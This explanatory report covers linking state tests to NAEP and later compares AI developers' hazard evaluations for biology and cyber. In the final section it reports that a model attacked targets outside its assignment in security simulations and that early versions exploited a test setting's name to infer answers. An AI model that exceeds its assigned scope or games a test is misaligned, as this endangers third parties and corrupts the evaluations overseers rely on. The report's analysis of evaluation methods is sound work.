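This estimate may be too pessimistic. McLaughlin predicted NAEP scores from state tests, whereas pupils in this scenario would answer actual NAEP questions. In most of the states he studied, NAEP's measurement error alone would give an interval about half as wide. The interval for three blocks is probably somewhat wider than that, because a pupil's own score could not draw on background information. Even an interval of 40 points would be wider than the range of scores that counts as proficient in 8th-grade mathematics.

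### A bank from which states choose

The third scenario gives states the most freedom. A national sample of pupils first answers a large bank of questions, so researchers know how difficult each one is. Each state then picks as many questions as it likes, places them anywhere in its own test and gives the test under its own rules. States get well-made questions that fit their curriculum, and they spend no testing time on topics they do not teach.

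The committee considered this design very poorly suited to comparing pupils, mainly because states choose the questions. Suppose that half of a bank covers algebra and half covers data analysis, and that pupils nationally find the two equally difficult. Three invented states teach these topics differently:

| State | Algebra questions answered correctly | Data questions answered correctly | Whole bank | Questions the state chooses |
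|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% (algebra only) |
| West | 40% | 80% | 60% | 80% (data only) |
| Central | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% (half of each) |

Central's pupils know most of the question bank but get the lowest national scores. Choosing questions that match a state's curriculum raises its scores, so this can happen without any state cheating. Knowing the national difficulty of each question does not help, because the algebra questions are easier for East's pupils than for the national sample. Teachers can increase the distortion by spending more time on the topics their state has chosen and less on the others.

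Secrecy is also harder to maintain than with NAEP blocks. If one state uses a question in March and another uses it in late April, teachers in the second state may hear about it in time to prepare their pupils. The planned national tests would have avoided this problem by using new questions every year and publishing the old ones (Riddle 1998, *National Tests*). Hoff reported that NAEP's governing board thought this would require 1,200 questions for each of the two tests.

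### The three conclusions

The National Research Council committee reached these conclusions:

1. Embedding part of a national test in state tests will not give valid, reliable and comparable national scores for individual pupils as long as there are substantial differences of either of two sorts. The embedded part may differ from the full national test in content, format or administration, or the state and national programmes may differ in ways that change how pupils respond to the embedded questions.
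2. A complete national test that produces individual scores can provide a common measure if all states give it under the same standard conditions. States can give their own questions separately at about the same time, and count some of the national questions towards the state score.
3. Embedding reduces testing time and appears more efficient than giving two tests, but in practice it is often complex and burdensome and may compromise the secrecy of the questions.

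The first conclusion is conditional, so its force depends on whether states could remove the differences. The committee thought they could remove some, for example by moving a state's test to the same month as the national one. But differences in how states use scores, in pupils' motivation and in secrecy might be impossible to remove. If states made their tests much more alike, embedding would work better, but there would be less need for it. The committee therefore did not recommend ways to improve this kind of embedding, and advised against using it, under most circumstances, to estimate individual scores on a national test that pupils do not take in full.

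Practical obstacles led to the third conclusion. In the 1997–98 school year, only 25 states tested both 4th-grade reading and 8th-grade mathematics, so many states had no suitable test in which to embed the questions. States that used NAEP blocks would have to train people to mark the written answers or pay for the marking. The analysis could delay results until pupils had moved up a grade, when a report on their 8th-grade mathematics would be of little use. According to the National Research Council, a Kansas testing expert told the committee that the state had planned to embed NAEP questions in 1992 but then dropped the idea.

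Achieve had also given up embedding by February 1999, while the committee was still at work. Its director of standards, Matthew Gandal, explained in *Achieve Planning New Math Test for 8th Grade* (Hoff, 1999) that embedding would not have produced results for each class and would have forced states to redesign and reprint their tests. "We couldn't sprinkle in four or five questions," he said. Achieve's staff had briefed the committee at its first meeting, so the two groups did not reach their views entirely independently.

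Achieve now proposed a separate 45-minute mathematics test for 8th graders, which states would give alongside their own tests starting in spring 2001. Officials from 19 states expressed interest. The proposal was close to the committee's second conclusion, which recommended giving the same complete test everywhere. But having questions count toward both tests would probably have saved little time, because Achieve wanted to cover advanced topics that most state tests left out.

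The second conclusion mentions standard conditions but not stakes, although the committee had said elsewhere that states must also use the scores in similar ways. Coaching could still inflate the results, and states could raise their averages by excluding weak pupils. The committee took no position on Clinton's national tests, but its conclusion gave some support to the idea behind them. Congress had ruled out those tests for the time being in the same Act that ordered the study, as NAEP's governing board acknowledged in the Federal Register (1999).

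### Groups and standards

The committee had little time to consider whether embedding could provide scores for schools, districts or states, and too little evidence to offer a conclusion. The National Research Council's *Common Measures for Purposes Other Than Individual Scores* explained that averaging helps here, as it does with links. A state could also give different pupils different extracts, as NAEP does, so that together they covered the whole national test. But differences between states in testing dates, accommodations and exclusions would still affect the averages. Most states let schools or local committees decide whether to exclude pupils with limited English, who made up more than 20 per cent of all pupils in states such as California and New Mexico.

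The committee was more hopeful about comparing the difficulty of standards. In 1996 Mark Musick, who led an association of southern states, had pointed out that 84 per cent of 8th graders met the mathematics standard in one state and only 13 per cent in another. He doubted that the pupils differed so much. Louisiana used embedding to find out how demanding its standards were. Childs and Hill put published NAEP blocks into a trial of questions for the state's new test, which let them place both sets of questions on one scale and compare the pass marks. They judged Louisiana's standards to be at least as difficult as NAEP's.

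The committee tentatively found that embedding may be a feasible way to make this comparison, but it called the inference "relatively undemanding". If a quarter of a state's pupils reach the proficient level on each of two tests, the standards are about equally difficult for that state. The two groups could still be largely different children, because one test might stress algebra and the other computation. A state can therefore learn that its pass mark is as hard to reach as NAEP's without learning which of its pupils or schools would do well on NAEP. Researchers later made this limited comparison for many states by locating each state's pass mark on the NAEP scale.

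## Links for groups and standards since 2000

The No Child Left Behind Act set a goal that every pupil should be proficient by 2014 but let each state decide what "proficient" meant. In 2005 Mississippi counted 89 per cent of its 4th graders as proficient in reading, and Massachusetts only 50 per cent. The two states' other results made it clear that the difference lay in the tests or the pass marks. Other pairs were harder to judge. In 8th-grade mathematics, 69 per cent of pupils met the state standard in Idaho and 70 per cent in West Virginia, but on NAEP 30 per cent of Idaho's pupils were proficient and only 17 per cent of West Virginia's. In *Utility and Validity of NAEP Linking Efforts*, Linn, McLaughlin and Thissen (2009) thought such a comparison was hardly a link, but said it made an easier standard in West Virginia more plausible.

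The Act also made a more exact comparison possible by requiring every state to take part in NAEP's reading and mathematics assessments every two years from 2003.

### State standards on the NAEP scale

Suppose that 60 per cent of a state's 8th graders meet its mathematics standard, and that their NAEP scores follow a bell curve with an average of 280 and an SD of 36. On a bell curve, 60 per cent of scores lie above the point 0.253 SDs below the average, which here is

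$$280 - 0.253 \times 36 \approx 271$$

The state's pass mark therefore has a *NAEP equivalent* of 271. In a second state, pupils do equally well on NAEP but only 30 per cent meet the state's standard, so the equivalent is about 299 and the standard is stricter. In a third state, 60 per cent pass, as in the first, but the NAEP average is 290. The equivalent there is 281, so this standard is also stricter than the first state's.

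In practice the researchers use the real distribution of scores instead of a bell curve. NAEP's *Methodological Notes* describe the steps. For each school in the NAEP sample, the researchers obtain the percentage of pupils who met the state's standard on the state's test. They weight these percentages to get one for the whole state, then find the NAEP score that the same percentage of the state's pupils exceed. Taking both sets of results from the same schools keeps the two groups of pupils nearly identical.

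McLaughlin and his colleague Bandeira de Mello developed this method to find out whether states and NAEP agreed about gains and about gaps between groups. Percentages of proficient pupils cannot show this unless the pass marks are equally strict. If two groups' averages are 1 SD apart and the pass mark lies halfway between them, 69 per cent of one group and 31 per cent of the other will pass, a gap of 38 percentage points. If the pass mark lies 1 SD above the stronger group's average, 16 and 2 per cent will pass, and the gap shrinks to 14 points although nobody's achievement has changed. As a by-product of this work, they found that states' standards varied greatly. The method became federal practice with NCES's *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2007), and further editions have followed every few years.

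Matching percentages always produces an answer, even when the answer is meaningless. One could take the percentage of pupils who live in large cities and find its "equivalent" on the NAEP scale in the same way. To guard against this, the researchers apply the state's NAEP equivalent to each school separately. If the link is sound, the share of a school's NAEP pupils who score above 271 should be close to the share who met the state's standard. The two shares never match exactly, because NAEP tests only 20 to 25 pupils in a school. The researchers therefore work out how large a mismatch chance alone would produce by comparing one part of NAEP's own estimates with another. They attribute the rest of the mismatch to real differences between the tests and express it as

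$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\text{average variance unique to each test}}{\text{variance common to both tests}}$$

where the variances refer to differences between schools. In 2003 the median for reading in the primary grades was about 0.25. If the two unique variances are equal, this corresponds to a correlation of .80 between schools' true results on the two tests. The researchers treat a relative error above 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation below .67, as a warning that the equivalent needs other evidence to support it. NAEP acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary.

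### How far the standards differ

The latest full edition uses results from 2022. Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, compared the strictest and most lenient state standards, using only states with data for all three years:

| | Range in 2013 | Range in 2019 | Range in 2022 | Distance from NAEP basic to proficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 76 points | 38 points | 49 points | 30 points |
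| Mathematics, grade 4 | 49 points | 38 points | 33 points | 35 points |
| Reading, grade 8 | 65 points | 52 points | 49 points | 38 points |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 53 points | 45 points | 52 points | 37 points |

Virginia's standard for "proficient" in 4th-grade reading was equivalent to 193 on the NAEP scale, while those of Massachusetts and Rhode Island were equivalent to 242, about 1.4 standard deviations higher. Of 50 state standards for "proficient", 42 fell in NAEP's basic range, six in its proficient range and two below basic.

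These labels are less exact than the scores they are based on. NCES places a standard in the higher of two levels if the margin of error reaches that level. The 4th-grade reading standards of the District of Columbia and Colorado were both equivalent to 233, five points below the proficient level. NCES classed the District's standard as proficient and Colorado's as basic because the District's estimate had a larger margin of error.

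Ten states used the same Smarter Balanced test with the same pass mark, so that mark should have been equivalent to the same NAEP score in each state. The technical notes to NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2026) list the states' results separately, and in 8th-grade reading the equivalent score was 262 in Idaho and 273 in Vermont. That difference of 11 points, or roughly 0.3 SD, is well above the 4 or so that sampling error would explain. Yee and Cramer suggested that such differences could come from what schools teach and from differences in content between the tests, as well as from chance. Ercikan had found the same problem in the 1990s, when one publisher's scale converted to different NAEP scores in different states. The mapping is therefore good enough to show that Massachusetts has a stricter standard than Virginia, but a difference of 5 or 10 points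 between two states may be weak evidence that their pass marks differ.

A NAEP equivalent also doesn't measure how good a state's pupils are. Virginia's 193 means only that the state set a lower standard for proficiency than Massachusetts did, not that its children read worse. It also doesn't show which pupils would pass a different test. Two pass marks can be equally hard to reach even if different pupils reach them, which is why the second committee thought that comparing standards required only a weak link between tests.

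NCES leaves out states where the state test and NAEP cover different pupils or content. In 2022 it could not map 12 states' standards in 8th-grade mathematics. In 11 of them, the state's results mixed the ordinary test with end-of-course tests in subjects such as algebra, and too few pupils had taken the ordinary test. NCES also warns that the mapping does not evaluate the state tests or show that states should copy NAEP's levels, which still have trial status by law.

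Even so, the mapping can show that a state has changed its standard when pass rates alone would not. Oklahoma's standard in 4th-grade reading was equivalent to 240 in 2022, among the highest in the country. Two years later the state announced that the share of proficient readers in that grade had risen by 24 percentage points. According to FutureEd's *The new NAEP scores highlight a standards gap in many states*, Oklahoma had lowered its standards, and officials did not say so when they released the results. In NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, Oklahoma's standard has dropped to the basic range. Those findings use a shortened method based on published state percentages, and NCES cautioned that results for 11 states changed between the preliminary and official versions last time. It planned to release the official version later in 2026.

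### A common scale for school districts

Mapping a pass mark uses one percentage from each state. Reardon and his colleagues tried something closer to what Congress had asked about in 1997. They wanted to put the average scores of school districts across the country on one scale, so that researchers could study why some districts do better than others. Federal law required every state to test pupils in grades 3 to 8 each year, but each state used its own test, and NAEP reported separately on only about 20 large urban districts.

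Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2018), in *Validation methods for aggregate-level test scale linking*, used state results from 2009 to 2013. Most states reported only how many pupils in each district fell into each of a few categories, usually four, so the researchers first had to estimate the districts' averages. They assumed that each district's scores followed a bell curve on some suitable version of the state's scale. Suppose a state's cut-offs lie half an SD below and above the state average. If 16 per cent of a district's pupils score below the lower cut-off and 50 per cent below the upper one, the upper cut-off is the district's average and the lower one is one district SD below it. The cut-offs are also one state SD apart, so the district's scores spread as widely as the state's, and its average is 0.5 SD higher.

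The second step places the district on the NAEP scale:

$$\text{district average on NAEP scale} = \mu_s + \frac{d}{\sqrt{\rho}}\,\sigma_s$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the state's average and SD on NAEP, $d$ is the district's distance from the state average in SDs of the state's test, and $\rho$ is that test's reliability. The reliability matters because random errors widen the spread of pupils' scores, which makes a district look closer to the state average than it is. Dividing by $\sqrt{\rho}$ corrects for this. In a state with a NAEP average of 280 and an SD of 36, a district 0.5 SD above average on a test with a reliability of .90 would get

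$$280 + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.90}} \times 36 \approx 299$$

A district equally far above average in a state whose NAEP average is 270 would get 289. The state's NAEP results set the overall level of its districts' scores, and the state's own test determines where each district falls relative to the others. NAEP tests only grades 4 and 8, and only every other year, so the researchers estimated the missing state results from the grades and years on either side. For grade 3, they extended the line between grades 4 and 8 downward.

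The method assumes that a state's districts have the same relative standing on the state's test as they would on NAEP. Reardon and colleagues called this a strong assumption and tested it.

### Checking the district scale

The most direct check came from the large urban districts, since NAEP had measured their averages and the researchers had not used those averages to build the link. There were 17 such districts in 2009 and 20 in 2011 and 2013, with fewer in 8th-grade mathematics. After allowing for sampling error, the linked averages compared with the real ones as follows, in NAEP points:

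| | Typical error | Average bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.2 | +1.2 | .96 |
| Mathematics | 4.8 | +2.5 | .95 |
| Both subjects | 4.1 | +1.8 | .95 |
| White pupils | 3.9 | +0.7 | .98 |
| Black pupils | 4.1 | +1.8 | .96 |
| Hispanic pupils | 4.1 | +2.1 | .94 |

The bias means the link placed these cities about 0.05 SD too high. The method fixes each state's average at its NAEP result, so it must have placed other districts in the same states slightly too low on average. The biases for white and Hispanic pupils differ by 1.4 points, much less than the errors of 3 to 7 points that the first committee thought North Carolina's link made for ethnic groups. The typical error was larger for Asian pupils, but the researchers had only five to ten districts for each comparison and advised against a separate link for that group.

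The bias could have arisen if the cities excluded more weak pupils from the state test, taught its content more closely than other districts did, motivated their pupils more, or inflated their scores. Some of the largest errors were in Atlanta in 2009, when there was systematic cheating on the state test. After investigators exposed the cheating, Atlanta's errors fell to the same size as those of other large districts. The errors there came from the scores that went into the link rather than from the formula, but they would still have misled anyone who relied on the linked scores.

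Twenty large cities are not typical of American school districts, so the researchers also compared the linked averages with averages on the Measures of Academic Progress, a commercial test that more than a fifth of all districts had chosen to give. They kept only districts where nearly all pupils took it. The two sets of averages correlated at .93, up from .87 before the researchers moved each state to its place on the NAEP scale. Much of the agreement existed before linking because the state tests and the commercial test ranked districts within a state similarly. The commercial test has a different scale, so this check could not reveal a bias in the linked averages. The districts that had chosen it were also not a representative sample.

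The linked scores also closely matched NAEP on differences between grades. In the urban districts, the linked averages rose by 10.8 points a grade in reading and 9.6 in mathematics, compared with 10.8 and 9.7 for NAEP's own averages. Changes from year to year were harder to check because the districts' NAEP trends differed little. In mathematics, the linked scores rose by an average of 0.4 points a year, while the NAEP scores rose by 0.9. Reardon and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the scale could measure a district's progress within a grade.

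In a final check, they left out the state NAEP results for 2011 and estimated them from the 2009 and 2013 results. The typical error for the urban districts stayed at just under 4 points, so filling in missing years this way added little error.

### Why this link worked

Many earlier links failed when researchers used them in a new place or a later year. Reardon and his colleagues avoided this by building a separate link for each state, subject, grade and year. Each state's average on the linked scale comes from NAEP, so it does not rise if all the state's schools prepare pupils for the state test at the expense of NAEP. Taking the averages from NAEP also protects the scale against the gradual drift of about 0.05 SD every two years that a later comparison of state and NAEP trends found.

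As with earlier links for groups, averaging removed most of the random error. Districts also differ a lot. The averages of the urban districts have an SD of about 10 points, so a typical error of 4 points leaves most of their order intact. The errors combine when two districts in different states are compared. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is about 5 points, even after the shared bias cancels. A difference of 20 points is almost certainly real, but a difference of 3 points is very weak evidence that the districts differ. Reardon and colleagues therefore advised against ranking districts from different states when their averages are close.

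The method cannot correct for differences between districts in the same state. Suppose one small district coaches its pupils for the state test and gains 0.2 SD that would not appear on NAEP. In the example above, its linked average would be almost 8 points too high. Fixing the state's average does not help, because one small district barely affects it. Comparisons of large cities with suburbs need care for the same reason, because the bias in the urban districts would appear as a small advantage for cities.

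The typical error is about 0.12 SD, more than twice the first committee's example target for a district's average. Whether that is too much depends on how the scale is used. An error this large would be hard to defend if a state used the scale to reward districts. It matters much less to someone studying how test scores vary with family income across thousands of districts, because most of the errors will cancel if they are unrelated to income.

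### Judging a link by its use

Reardon and his colleagues were arguing against a considerable body of opinion. They noted that both the first committee's report and a 2007 chapter by Thissen had treated links as doubtful even for groups. At a 1964 symposium, four leading specialists had already warned that conversions between different tests would depend on the group used to build them and that people would misinterpret the results despite any cautions. Linn and colleagues observed that these warnings did little to reduce the demand for conversions.

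Their own paper proposed judging a link by how likely it is to lead its users to a wrong conclusion. That likelihood depends heavily on how the link is used, as with the two main American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their publishers issue tables that match scores on one to scores on the other, although the tests differ in content. When researchers built such tables separately from the applicants to two colleges, the matched SAT totals differed by as much as 40 points on a scale from 400 to 1600. An error that large would badly distort a college's average. But near the colleges' admission cut-offs, using a college's own table instead of the national one changed the consistency of decisions by only about 0.01, because the other errors in an applicant's score were at least as large. Linking error that is the same for everyone can therefore matter more for an average than for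 decisions about individuals, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Linn and colleagues also thought that people who ask for a link may really want to know how two tests are related. A link fails if the relationship differs between boys and girls, but a study that only describes the relationship could report that difference as a finding. Such a study needs pupils' scores on both tests, which researchers have rarely been able to get for NAEP and state tests. The mapping of state standards relies on totals, so its users must assume how individual pupils' scores on the two tests correspond.

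Some comparisons need no link. Ho and Haertel proposed measuring the gap between two groups by the chance that a randomly chosen pupil from one scores higher than a randomly chosen pupil from the other. If the groups' scores follow bell curves with equal SDs and averages 1 SD apart, this chance is about 76 per cent. The figure depends only on the order of the scores, so one can compare a gap on a state test with the gap between the same groups on NAEP without converting scores. The method also works for trends, with last year's pupils as one group and this year's as the other. It cannot compare pupils in two states that give different tests, because nobody knows how to rank those pupils against each other.

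### Choosing between tests

Linking tests became a practical issue again when states considered letting schools choose which test to give. Florida's legislature asked whether schools could give the ACT or the SAT in place of the state's own high-school tests in English and algebra. The state would have converted the results to its own scale and used them to compare schools. According to the National Academy of Education, a commissioned study found in 2018 that many pupils would have been placed at different performance levels on the three tests, in some cases several levels apart. Using the ACT or SAT instead of the state's tests would also have made schools with many weak pupils look better and schools with strong pupils look worse. Florida dropped the idea, as California had dropped a similar plan in the 1990s.

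The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, lets a district use a nationally recognised college admission test instead of the state's high-school test if the substitute passes a federal review that covers its content. Oklahoma adopted the SAT as its state test, let districts use the ACT, and relied on the publishers' matching tables to put both on one scale. When the National Academy of Education examined the practice in 2020, no state had got both tests through the federal review.

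Instead of linking different tests, states can share one, as the second committee had recommended. Two groups of states tried this after 2010 with federal money, but by 2020 only 14 states and two territories remained in either. One of the groups, the Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers, let schools give its test on paper or on computer. In the first year, pupils scored higher on paper, by about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in English. The difference halved in the second year and had almost disappeared by the third, perhaps because pupils got used to the computers. Until then, the states that shared the test did not have a common measure, which the second committee had distinguished from a common test.

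Proposals to give states and districts more freedom in testing reopen the 1997 question about linking tests only if officials keep comparing schools that take different tests. Those comparisons would need scores that are close to interchangeable, which neither the mapping of pass marks nor the district scale provides. The NCES mapping compares how strict standards are, and Reardon and his colleagues said explicitly that they did not intend their results for high-stakes accountability. Districts that could choose their test would also have a reason to pick the one that made their results look best, which would undermine the assumption behind the district scale.

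### The 1998 verdict in the light of later work

The first committee's opening conclusion was that comparing "the full array" of state and commercial tests on a single scale was not feasible. The committee was answering a question about individual pupils, and later evidence supports its answer. Florida's study found large errors in individual classifications even for tests that served similar purposes, and Reardon and his colleagues did not attempt scores for individual pupils. Read literally, though, the conclusion now looks too broad, because researchers have since put the average scores of districts in all 50 states on one scale with measurable errors.

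Later researchers also had data that the committee lacked. In 1998 states could still decline to take part in NAEP, and few researchers had any way of checking a link for districts. Regular NAEP results from every state later let researchers renew the link each time, and results from large cities let them measure its error. The links that have worked since then all depend on a national test that every state takes under the same conditions, although supporters of linking in 1997 had hoped that it would make a national test unnecessary. These links extend NAEP's results to districts without NAEP results and to pass marks set outside NAEP. If states stopped taking NAEP, researchers would have to reuse old links, and the errors that the committee warned about would return.

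## AI developers' hazard suites measured against the committees' criteria

Before releasing a new model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each developer has its own set of tasks for this, or *hazard suite*, and reports the results in a system card or similar document about the model's testing and safeguards. Anyone who wants to know which company's model is more dangerous must therefore compare scores from different tests. Congress asked in 1997 whether scores from different state tests could be put on a common scale, and the same question applies here.

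Both committees wrote only about pupils, so applying their criteria to AI models is an argument by analogy. Their findings about school tests may not hold for tests of AI models. But one can check a hazard suite on every factor the committees examined: content, format, testing conditions, scoring, margins of error and stakes.

### Thresholds and the suites that inform them

Developers run hazard suites to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown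 flaws in many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel weapons.

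The developers also cover different risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists three areas tested under the company's scaling policy. Cybersecurity is not among them, although Anthropic reported extensive cyber results for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers cybersecurity and three other areas. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes a cyber benchmark from Google DeepMind researchers with eight challenges in four skills.

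| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documents | September 2026 | May to September 2026 | September to November 2025 |
| Risk areas | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misalignment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; AI research; manipulation |
| Biology | Laboratory troubleshooting for High; predicting experimental results for Critical | Includes the Virology Capabilities Test, for CB-1 | One risk area shared with chemical, radiological and nuclear threats |
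| Cyber tasks | Finding and exploiting software flaws; reverse engineering | Includes ExploitBench, ExploitGym and tests on Firefox | Reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, avoiding detection |
| What cyber results inform | The Critical threshold | No area on the scaling policy's list | A Critical Capability Level |

All three companies released newer models in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so parts of their suites may have changed since.

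OpenAI uses the Virology Capabilities Test in assessing its High threshold, and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic uses it in assessing CB-1. If the companies set different cutoffs on the test, the same score could trigger safeguards at one and not at the other, just as the same NAEP performance passed in one state and failed in another.

### Pass marks for biology

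OpenAI used four tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the High level in biology. All four concern problems in laboratory work, because OpenAI thinks lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. It based an indicative pass mark for each test on the performance of human experts. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, it calculated Astra's score twice, counting refusals first as wrong answers and then as right ones.

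| Test | Answer format | Questions | Pass mark | Refusals wrong | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose every true statement | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published procedures) | Short written answer | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | One of four choices | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | Short written answer | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

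With refusals counted as right, Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

These pass marks depend on who was in the norm group, which is also a weakness of percentiles on commercial school tests. Three of them are estimates of the 80th percentile among experts, based on 36 virologists for the first test, 19 scientists for the second and 12 for the fourth. Even if the 12 were a random sample of their profession, there would be a 7 per cent chance ($0.8^{12}$) that all of them scored below its true 80th percentile. The mark for tacit knowledge is instead the score that experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer, which is usually right more often than one expert's.

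A short test adds further uncertainty to a score. Astra's 90 per cent on tacit knowledge means 54 correct answers out of 60. If those questions are a random sample of all possible questions on the subject, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 95 per cent, so its lower end is at the pass mark.

### Content

The committees' first concern was whether two tests with the same label sample the same skills. In OpenAI's biology suite, Astra scored about twice the experts' mark on virology but fell short of the mark on published laboratory procedures. A developer that used only one of these tests would have reported either a clear pass or a failure, depending on which it chose.

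Two models can also rank in a different order on different tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's card, Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on the Virology Capabilities Test. But on another SecureBio test, WCB, it scored 61.6 per cent against 67.6 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. No link that converts higher scores on one test into higher scores on the other can reproduce both results. However, these scores leave out every question a model refused to answer, which weakens the evidence for a reversal. If the two models refused different questions, SecureBio in effect scored them on different tests, as would happen if states could pick their own questions from a national bank.

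In cybersecurity the scores of a single model vary even more. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both ask a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use them. Astra scored 100 per cent on the first and 42.4 per cent on the second, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported. The table compares these tests with three others that OpenAI or its outside testers used:

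| Test | Task | What counts as success | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in one browser component | Steps achieved across five attempts, with partial credit | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel | Full attack through the intended flaw only | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled files, made from 19 programs, function without the source code | All six objectives, in at least one of four attempts | 99.2% |
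| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those used in OpenAI's systems | Recovery of a protected file | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security firm Irregular | Attack real software and hardware | Challenge solved | 38% (86 of 226) |

A developer could describe Astra's cyber skills as perfect or as moderate by choosing which row to report. Part of the spread reflects difficulty, which equating could adjust for if the tests were otherwise alike, but they also measure different skills. On another of Irregular's suites, Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent for finding and exploiting flaws but 52 per cent for evasion. Astra would score 88 per cent on a suite that gave three-quarters of its weight to the first skill, and 64 per cent on one that gave three-quarters to evasion. Google DeepMind's researchers treat avoiding detection as one of their four skills, while OpenAI's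 own automated tests mostly cover finding and exploiting flaws.

The word "hardened", on which OpenAI's Critical threshold depends, also means different things in different suites. Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into the official release of a browser and a hardened operating system. These findings are compatible because the targets were different, but a developer relying on Irregular's tests alone would have had a weaker case for placing Astra at Critical.

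Developers also change their suites quickly. For Astra, OpenAI dropped two tests of Critical biology and added three, and it retired its older cyber tests because models had begun to score near the maximum. Ten weeks later it published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) described several tasks on that card that he had not seen before, such as predicting whether an experiment will support a hypothesis and carrying out a simulated laboratory workflow. New tests can represent the threat better than old ones, but they make trends harder to follow, just as states lost their trends when they changed tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform a threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which results counted.

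### The harness and the conditions of testing

A model takes a test through a *harness*, the software, tools and settings that connect it to the tasks. The harness determines, for example, whether the model can run code, how long it can work and what happens when its record of earlier steps gets too long.

Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a suite's tasks with a plain harness and 90 per cent with one that has better tools for managing the model's context during long tasks. If one company used the plain harness and another used the better one, comparing their models' scores would lead to very different conclusions than if both had used the same harness.

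The committees would probably have chosen the plain harness for every model, since they wanted everyone tested under the same conditions. That makes the scores comparable but may understate what some models can do. For a hazard test, there is a good argument for giving each model the harness that suits it best. A criminal will use whatever software makes the model work best, so the higher score may be the better guide to danger. But part of any difference between models' scores will then come from the harness.

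In the first committee's terms, a harness that manages a model's memory is an accommodation, like large print, if the test is meant to measure what an attacker could achieve with the model and ordinary tools. It is a modification, like reading a reading test aloud, if the test is meant to measure how well the model can keep track of a long task by itself.

Time limits and the exact target can also determine the result of a hazard test. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra had web access and could direct up to 64 copies working in parallel. It produced its first working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Testers would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day, and would have recorded a success too early if they had not examined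 the browser closely.

Mistakes in the setup can also change the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error had given both models more access at the start than the researchers intended. They still had no login details, so their success was real, but the test no longer measured whether they could get into the network from outside. The two models can still be compared with each other because the same error affected both, but comparing either with a model tested on another organisation's network would be unsound.

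Test conditions that are easy to overlook include the names of software settings and the wording of instructions. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test software had a name containing "single_true". AISI ran simulated security exercises to see whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. These exercises tested behaviour rather than skill, but the second committee had likewise warned that instructions can change how pupils answer.

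### Attempts, refusals and cheating

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in a share $p$ of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If one success in any attempt counts as a pass, a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time will score 20 per cent with one attempt, 59 per cent with four and 67 per cent with five. Irregular's results for Astra show the same effect. Astra solved nine of the suite's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. Which figure is better depends on the threat. An attacker who can try again unnoticed needs only one success, while an attacker who will be caught after the first failure needs a reliable model.

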